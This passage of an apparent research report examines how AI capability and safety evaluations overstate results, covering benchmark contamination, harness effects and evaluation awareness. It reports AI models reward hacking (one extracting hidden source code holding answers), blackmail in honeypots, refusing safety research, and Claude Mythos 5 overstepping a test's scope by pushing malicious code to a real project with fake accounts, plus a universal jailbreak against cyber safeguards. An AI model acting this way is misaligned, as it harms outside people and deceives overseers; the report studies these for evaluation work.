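| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the GPT-5.4 Pro results and notes that neither difference is statistically significant. On Tiers 1–3, the difference is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 15. If the two groups of problems are equally hard, the inflation could be anywhere from zero to about 25 points.

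On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems at least once, five of them from the withheld group. Seeing a problem is unlikely to make it harder, so the most likely explanation is that the 20 withheld problems are easier. That difference in difficulty could hide some inflation in the scores on the problems OpenAI had seen. Models from Google or Anthropic would be a useful comparison, because their developers have seen neither group. If those models also did about 30 points better on the withheld problems, there would be no sign that OpenAI's access had inflated its models' scores.

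The answer key was also unreliable. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after an audit that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed similar, so both original figures for o3 were probably too low. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the new version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, so OpenAI's access was evidently not necessary for a high score.

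### Nine tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Comparisons are much less exact when outside evaluators choose their own questions. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre within NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. DeepSeek's own figures made the model look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) judged it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

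| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
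| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Math | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Math | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Math | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

CAISI describes two of these tests, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, as held-out. Both are private tests collected independently of DeepSeek, not splits of DeepSeek's data. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language, and CAISI counts how many hidden test cases the new version passes. The ARC Prize Foundation supplied the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a limited number of outside parties may have seen.

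CAISI took some precautions against an unfair result. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones DeepSeek did well on. It ran the model on servers it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also repeated DeepSeek's GPQA test and got the same result, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain low scores on other tests.

### From nine scores to a lag in months

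To combine the results, CAISI used an approach inspired by item response theory, a method for scoring school exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that model i solves task j is

P(i solves j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model doesn't have to take every test, because the other models' results show how hard each task is.

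CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have a chance of about 76% and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI then compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating with the progress of the best US models over time and estimated that it was about eight months behind them.

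The formula assigns each model a single ability rating. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three math tests but did much worse on the hacking exercises. The rating averages these strengths and weaknesses, so the lag in months depends on the mix of tests. The lag would be smaller for a customer who needs a model for math and larger for one who needs it for network security.

### Two more Chinese models

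CAISI found a similar disagreement when it tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The company put the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2's overall rating was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

| | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Fall in points |
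|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 |

In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 was about 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public test, which alone doesn't fit Z.ai's claim. GLM-5.2's score then fell about 7 points more than Opus 4.8's from the public test to the private one. Based on CAISI's standard errors, that difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it isn't good evidence that GLM-5.2's public score was unusually inflated.

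In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their report covers only the model's ability to attack computer systems (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, a set of 41 public tasks on exploiting web browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved on about half of the tasks. In a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, while the best US models averaged 28.5. The evaluation doesn't compare these results with Moonshot's own figures, so it can't measure any inflation in them. But a second government took part, and other researchers can repeat the ExploitBench tests.

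### Do three tests drive the result?

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert (2026), who follow open models closely, criticise CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek. They attribute the large difference in ratings to three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. They point out that CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated the rest, and that it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

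CAISI gave its five domains equal weight, and did the same for the benchmarks within each domain. Averaging the published scores this way gives Opus 4.6 70.7% on the nine tests and DeepSeek V4 Pro 63.1%, a lead of 7.7 points when calculated from the unrounded averages. ARC-AGI-2 contributed 3.4 points to that lead, CTF-Archive-Diamond 2.8 and PortBench 1.6. These add up to slightly more than the whole lead, so the two models were practically level on the other six tests combined. This average only approximates CAISI's rating, which also draws on older benchmarks.

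Removing the two private tests reduces the leads less than removing all three tests does. With those two removed and the four remaining domains weighted equally, Opus 4.6's lead falls from 7.7 to 4.0 points, and GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro falls from 20.0 to 13.4 points. Almost all of Opus 4.6's remaining lead comes from the hacking exercises, which CAISI now describes as a public benchmark.

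Brand and Lambert also cite Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which uses other benchmarks and a similar statistical method. On that index, the best open models have been about three to seven months behind since early 2025, which is between DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's of eight. However, Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

### Tests that only one agency can run

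Nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench is a fair test. Faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro might lower some models' scores more than others'. Committing to the test in advance doesn't solve this problem, because a test can be faulty before anyone sees a score.

The agency also has a political role. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced an earlier evaluation from September 2025, quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". An agency in this position could favour its own country's companies without falsifying anything, for instance by choosing kinds of tasks that their models do well.

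One reply to this suspicion is that CAISI published results that favour DeepSeek, including its math scores and its lower cost than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Another is that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same on PortBench as GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, so the test doesn't simply divide models by country.

CAISI had found a similar pattern on public tests before PortBench entered the comparison. In late 2025, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, mostly on public benchmarks. The model beat GPT-5 on a math test, 93.1% to 91.8%, and nearly matched it on a test of general knowledge. It trailed GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, 56.2% to 63.0%, and by more on a public set of hacking exercises, 40.0% to 73.5%. The lag in hacking and software tasks therefore isn't just a product of secret tests, although CAISI ran the public tests itself too.

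CAISI tests American and Chinese models differently in two ways. It tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. This makes sense for measuring danger, but ordinary customers don't get those versions. CAISI also runs the Chinese models on its own servers, but tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by sending its private questions to cloud services. If the questions leaked through those services, only the American models would benefit, though there is no sign that this has happened.

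A university or another government's institute could address the doubts about PortBench without making its tasks public. It could inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, run them on a few models and publish the results.

### What PortBench says about inflation

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified. The choice of reference model almost entirely determines how much of this gap is excess.

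| Reference model | Fall of the reference, in points | Excess fall of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 27 |
| Opus 4.6 | 19 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32 | −2 |

GPT-5.4 mini is the most informative reference of the three. CAISI chose it for a cost comparison after excluding American models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost much more. If DeepSeek's public scores had been unusually inflated, its model should have done worse than GPT-5.4 mini on the private test, but the two did about equally well. Both models' scores may be inflated, since OpenAI has found signs that models were trained on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. But the result gives no reason to think that DeepSeek's score is more inflated than GPT-5.4 mini's.

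As with the two versions of FrontierCode, the strongest models may also simply be better at large tasks, such as rewriting a whole program. Each excess has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so only the comparison with GPT-5.5 is clearly beyond chance.

### Harness and budget

Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI and Epoch AI test models with simple, standard programs (harnesses), while developers train their models to work in more elaborate ones, such as Claude Code, which manage files, tools and long tasks. Brand and Lambert note that simple harnesses make models look as if they can't yet move whole applications from one programming language to another, although Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has already moved from Zig to Rust with a million changed lines of code.

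The harness can affect a score as much as the choice of model does. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. By comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on that test. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and a standard one on another benchmark.

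Even the wording of a prompt can affect scores. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on math with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. All the math scores in CAISI's main comparison lie between 95% and 100%, so the choice of prompt could move a model from first place to last.

Budgets differ even more. CAISI allowed models one million tokens (the pieces of words that models process) for each PortBench or hacking task, with different weights for different kinds of tokens. The limit was 100 million for the simulated network attack and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of the budget and harness.

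OpenAI says evaluators should use the strongest set-up that a capable user would have when testing whether a model can do something at all. To find out which of two models is better, it says they should give both the same tasks, budget and scoring, and either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. CAISI's results are mainly comparisons of this second kind, so they are weak evidence of the most that DeepSeek V4 Pro can do and better evidence of its rank, though a shared harness can still suit one model more than another.

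The same problem arises when a developer tests its competitors. Fortune (2026) compared versions of the web page on which OpenAI announced its Astra model on September 3, 2026. A score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% shortly after publication, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. The score for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol moved from 83% to 80.5% and back. OpenAI told reporters that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. Whatever the cause, Fable 5.1's score fell by almost ten points in three hours, more than many of the leads that developers advertise.

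### The same runs, graded differently

Two evaluators can even disagree about what happened in a single set of runs. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is the number of hours a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

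METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. When METR stopped counting them, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The model, questions, harness and answers were the same. If a developer had published the first figure and an outside evaluator the second, readers might easily have blamed the difference on leaked questions.

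The problem was worse for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates:

| How METR treats the runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
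| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding the runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the effect of the grading rule depends partly on the harness.

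### Choosing which tests to report

A developer can make a model look better than it is by reporting only favorable benchmarks, even if every score is accurate. Suppose a model and its rival are equally good on average over 20 benchmarks, but the difference on each one varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer reports only the ten on which its model does best against the rival, the model appears to be about 4 points ahead. An outsider who repeats those ten tests will confirm the scores. Epoch AI's check of GPQA scores could not have detected this kind of selection.

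Developers can also leave out some of a benchmark's tasks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of problems with its infrastructure. If a model solved 70% of the 477 and would have failed all the others, its score on the full set would be about 67%. CAISI uses 489 of the tasks, so two scores labeled SWE-bench Verified may not cover the same tasks.

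The difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't measure score inflation, because the two sets of tests differ. DeepSeek chose benchmarks on which its model matched the American ones, while CAISI included harder tests of hacking, programming and puzzles. DeepSeek may have picked the tests its customers care about, or the ones that made its model look good. CAISI was selective in the chart contrasting the two sets, which shows only the CAISI benchmarks on which DeepSeek lags. The eight-month estimate doesn't have this problem, because it uses CAISI's whole set.

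Committing to a set of tests in advance prevents choosing tests based on their results, but it doesn't address leaks or tuning to a familiar style of question. To detect those, CAISI would need new questions of the same kind as those in the tests DeepSeek reported, like the problems Scale AI commissioned to imitate GSM8K. CAISI's GPQA run used the same questions, and PortBench used a different kind of task, so neither shows how many points DeepSeek's model would lose on new questions of the same kind.

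## Safety behaviour on developers' tests and in separate audits

Developers also test how a whole model behaves, for example whether it deceives people or sabotages its assigned work. Serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use, so they write scenarios to provoke it. If they train the model on similar scenarios, its score can improve without much change in its behaviour elsewhere, just as a prompt classifier can score well by recognising where the prompts came from. Researchers at Anthropic have seen this in their own models.

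### Training on scenarios like the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used three honeypot tests, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave in a fictional situation. In one the model can blackmail someone, in another it can sabotage research, and in the third it can frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, the model handles a company's email, learns that an executive plans to wipe the model, and finds evidence that he is having an affair.

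Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. Its training on internet text had ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the text couldn't have included them.

The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of new scenarios with the same structure, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the model avoided the unethical option, and trained Sonnet 4 on those. In another version, they told the model to think carefully about ethics when responding, then removed that instruction before training. They also built a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice.

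| Further training of Sonnet 4 | Amount of training text | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

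Kutasov and colleagues then ran some of these models through an automated alignment assessment, a broader set of tests that the training scenarios did not imitate. Training on the similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on these tests. The model trained to give advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour.

Harder questions can't explain this result, because the comparison is between versions of one model before and after training, and neither test changed in between. The assessment could also detect an improvement, since training on the advice data produced one. A developer that looked only at the honeypots would have reported a fall from 22% to about 1% for both models, although only one had improved more generally. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the similar scenarios risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

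Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. The company trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, and the later Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots without that training. Yet in situations far from the training scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Other changes between the two models could have contributed to this difference, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment. It does show that two models with nearly perfect scores on a developer's test can behave very differently in other situations.

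### Training that carried over

The advice data worked partly because, in the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of honeypot runs, almost as often as before training, so changing the kind of scenario was not enough by itself.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on other material unlike the test: documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses.

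In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then on the same examples of good behaviour. The models could end up with different values. A held-out split of those examples might not reveal the differences, because they appear in situations the examples don't cover.

On a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Companies that build products on a model often rename it, so a test that always uses the developer's name for the model could make it look safer than it is for those companies' customers.

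Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

### How separate Anthropic's audits were

The assessment in *Teaching Claude Why* used different situations from the training data, but the same company built both. The company also wrote the constitution that guided the training answers. If the constitution omits some kind of harm, the training data and the assessment could both omit it too. An outside group's definition of misbehaviour might include behaviour that both leave out.

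Repeated testing can also cause adaptive overfitting. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets, and their standard process is to refine a remedy until it works on a held-out test. This could make the best dataset look somewhat better than it is, and the risk grows each time the researchers consult the same audit. However, the fall from 22% to about 1% is far too large to come mostly from picking the version that scored best by chance.

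The experiment is therefore good evidence that shared scenarios can inflate a safety score, but weaker evidence of how the improved model would do in someone else's audit.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic tested for sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. TechBriefly (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did about as well as Anthropic's own models. Anthropic was more concerned about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It found some sycophancy in every model except o3.

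VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models, including o3, o4-mini and Claude 4, resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). General chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. The companies used different tests, so this finding probably doesn't depend on one company's way of writing prompts.

These findings rank models on one company's tests, so they don't measure, for example, how much OpenAI's own tests overstated the safety of GPT-4.1. That would require two scores for the same behaviour, one from each company. Some of the disagreement could also come from different rules about misuse, as it did with Meta's and OpenAI's prompt filters.

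An exchange could measure the advantage of familiar tests if both companies ran both models on both test suites and scored the same behaviour on the same scale. If a company's familiarity with its own test adds the same amount, h, to either model's score, then

2h = (A's model on A's test − A's model on B's test) + (B's model on B's test − B's model on A's test)

In results published by Inan and colleagues, Llama Guard scored 0.098 higher on Meta's test than on OpenAI's, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.092 higher on OpenAI's test than on Meta's. Averaging these differences gives an h of 0.095 and cancels out the quality of each model and the difficulty of each test. For chatbots as for filters, h would include both inflation and real differences in policy. The calculation needs actual scores, so a broad finding that one model is more sycophantic than another is not enough.

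Anthropic tested its competitors again in a summer 2026 study, which ran simulated agent tasks on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, as well as its own. The study supplies only half of the scores in the formula, and the rest would have to come from those companies' tests of Claude.

### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

MLCommons' safety benchmark, AILuminate, could provide a cleaner comparison, between a model's scores on practice prompts and on official prompts. Both sets are random samples from the same pool, so a difference between the two scores could come only from chance or from the developer's use of the practice prompts.

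With 12,000 prompts per set, a comparison of one model's scores on the two sets could detect small differences. If the model gave unsafe answers to 1% of prompts in each set, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.25 percentage points. However, no such comparison seems to have been published.

A difference close to zero would rule out heavy tuning to the particular practice prompts, but not to the habits of the three suppliers who wrote both sets. If one supplier usually uses the same few phrases in harmful requests, a model could learn to refuse prompts with those phrases and do well on both sets. If MLCommons labelled the prompts by supplier, a developer could check for this by running a leave-one-source-out test of a whole chatbot, with each supplier as a source.

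### What an outside test of Mythos 5 revealed

Outside tests of agents have uncovered behaviour that is hard to provoke with single prompts, but their results depend heavily on the situation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed instances of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a prerelease version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in safety research, which is a problem for a company that wants to use them for it.

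In July 2026, the institute found much more serious behaviour during a test that was not about alignment, in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that the incident caused no real-world harm.

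UK AISI had given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity were off. The institute notes that the public doesn't get models in this form. The 9 in 43 figure therefore reflects behaviour that the model's own training failed to prevent without those safeguards, and isn't an estimate of how often customers would see it.

Anthropic investigated the transcripts separately and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes recent incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both problems in earlier system cards, the reports that accompany its models. On that account, the outside test added evidence of how far these already known tendencies could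 go.

### Good answers and bad actions

The institute then examined why the model had acted this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the model from a summary of its work in the original run, taken just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced the internet with a simulator so that the model could not affect anyone, and edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

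The researchers let the model continue in some runs and asked it about the situation in others. When asked after about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When left to continue, it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

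Asking a model what it should do can therefore give the opposite safety result from observing what it does. Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Both measurements start from the same summary, so a difference in scenarios can't explain the gap. For some of the six, the gap shrank or disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends partly on the question.

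Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lack the details of Anthropic's training needed to test this. *Teaching Claude Why* makes the explanation plausible. Nearly all the alignment data Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Adding unused tools and more varied instructions to chat exercises later produced a small but significant improvement on the honeypots.

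To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the institute built 100 simulated security exercises and ran eight models on them. It counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason models gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
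| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so it might attack if there were fewer. Even for Opus 5.5, zero attacks in 100 scenarios would be consistent with a true attack rate of up to about 3%, assuming the scenarios were independent and each counted once.

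The scenarios aren't fully independent either, because one automated process produced them all and Claude Opus 5 ran the simulation for every model. The same problem arises with 10,000 prompts from six sources. An automated process lets an outside evaluator generate hundreds of scenarios cheaply, but they may share patterns that the process introduces.

### Models that recognise a test

A separate collection loses much of its value if the model can tell that it is a test. Suppose a model recognises a test in a share a of runs and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves at a rate r in the others, the evaluator observes

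observed rate = (1 − a) × r

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If it recognised 90% of the developer's scenarios and 50% of an outsider's, it would misbehave in 1% of the developer's and 5% of the outsider's. The gap of 4 percentage points would look like inflation from shared collection, though it would come entirely from how realistic the two tests were. If the model recognised 90% of both, both scores would be 1%, well below the true rate of 10%.

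A model may learn to recognise tests if they were collected in the same way as its training data. Training on thousands of artificial honeypots, for example, could teach it what honeypots look like, so that it behaves well only when it sees one. This may have happened with Sonnet 4.5, which had such training. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. To help with the audit before release, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated using steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs.

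In the UK institute's exercises, the newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5 and were much more likely to recognise an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit training for it.

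Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. If it recognised the test only in those runs, its attack rate in the rest was about 61%. Under the formula, awareness alone could explain the drop from 61% to Mythos 5.1's 0.3% only if Mythos 5.1 recognised the test in about 99.5% of runs and never attacked when it did. The figure for Opus 5, which had an attack rate of 1%, would be about 98%. If the models recognised the test less often than that, something else must have improved too.

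Nobody can measure recognition that precisely. Mythos 5 raised the idea that the exercise was an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards about the exercise's purpose, 45% of its answers identified it at least partly as one. The higher figure can't simply replace the lower one in the formula, because if Mythos 5 had recognised the test in 45% of runs and never attacked in those, it could have attacked in at most 55% of all runs, not 60%. Either the question prompted some of the answers, or the model sometimes attacked despite recognising the test.

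Awareness can also vary greatly between versions of one test. Apollo Research found signs of it in 52% of GPT-5.5's samples in one condition but 0% in the counterfactual versions. An average over all conditions would have hidden this difference.

A model that believes its surroundings are fake can also score worse on safety, because it may attack more readily if it thinks no real person is involved. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Part of the increase could reflect this belief, since the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Such a belief can also be wrong, as when Mythos 5 described real people as simulated in July.

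Anthropic's own safety case, the *Risk Report* (2026), lists this among its limitations: "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

### Tests made from real use

A developer can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building it from real traffic. The developer takes past conversations from users who allow it, removes the model's last answer from each and has a new model write that answer instead. The prompts don't look artificial, because real users wrote them for their own purposes. They also cover subjects that the developer's test writers may never have thought of.

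This works best for ordinary chats, where the new model has to produce only one reply. An agent may open a web page or file that the original run never opened, and the tester then has to invent it. The UK institute's experiment on the July incident had this problem because it began with the record of a real run but used a simulator for everything that followed. GPT-6 Astra detected the simulation so often that the researchers left the model out of the results.

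Real traffic is also an inefficient way to find rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Written scenarios can concentrate on dangerous situations, but they look more like tests. Because the developer holds the traffic, outsiders depend on the developer to grant access and choose which conversations to include.

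Searching past records requires no simulation. After four other incidents in which Claude reached the internet during security tests, Anthropic scanned a large group of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. All four occurred in tests built by one evaluation partner, where a misconfiguration gave Claude internet access although it had been told it had none.

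The search is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but another model's justifications can mislead a reviewing model. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

### The missing comparison

None of this evidence directly measures how much a developer's safety suite overstates the safety of a frontier model. *Teaching Claude Why* compares two sets of tests from one company. The 2025 exchange used outside tests but did not match them to the developers' own, and Anthropic has not published a score for the behaviour tested in the UK institute's exercises. No published study seems to have run a developer's suite and a matching outside suite on the same version of a frontier model.

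To compare a model's safety behaviour on its developer's tests and in a separate audit, the developer and the auditors would first have to agree on the behaviour to measure, such as lying to a user about completed work. Each group would write its scenarios without seeing the other's. They would run both sets on the same version of the model with the same tools, budget and safeguards, and each group would grade all the results, so that they could distinguish differences between the scenarios from differences between the graders. Running a second company's model on both sets would show whether one set was more likely to provoke the behaviour. The testers would also have to measure how often each model recognised the scenarios in each set as tests.

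Larger differences in misbehaviour rate take fewer scenarios to detect. An 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 5% would require about 280 independent scenarios in each group. Distinguishing 1% from 2% would require about 2,300 in each group, and more if a few writers or one automated process produced them.

Confidentiality is an obstacle, but evaluators working inside a company could run both sets without publishing either. The investigation of the July incident shows that such cooperation is possible. A few researchers at Anthropic and the UK institute could read the full transcripts under agreed terms, and the institute is sharing them with METR for independent review.

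## How outside evaluators obtain their test data

An outside evaluator may use test data supplied by the developer. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks, OpenAI supplied the harmful requests. According to OpenAI, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. It worked across the supplied requests, including in long, multi-step tasks. The institute also built a harness that kept applying the pattern after the safeguards blocked an attempt.

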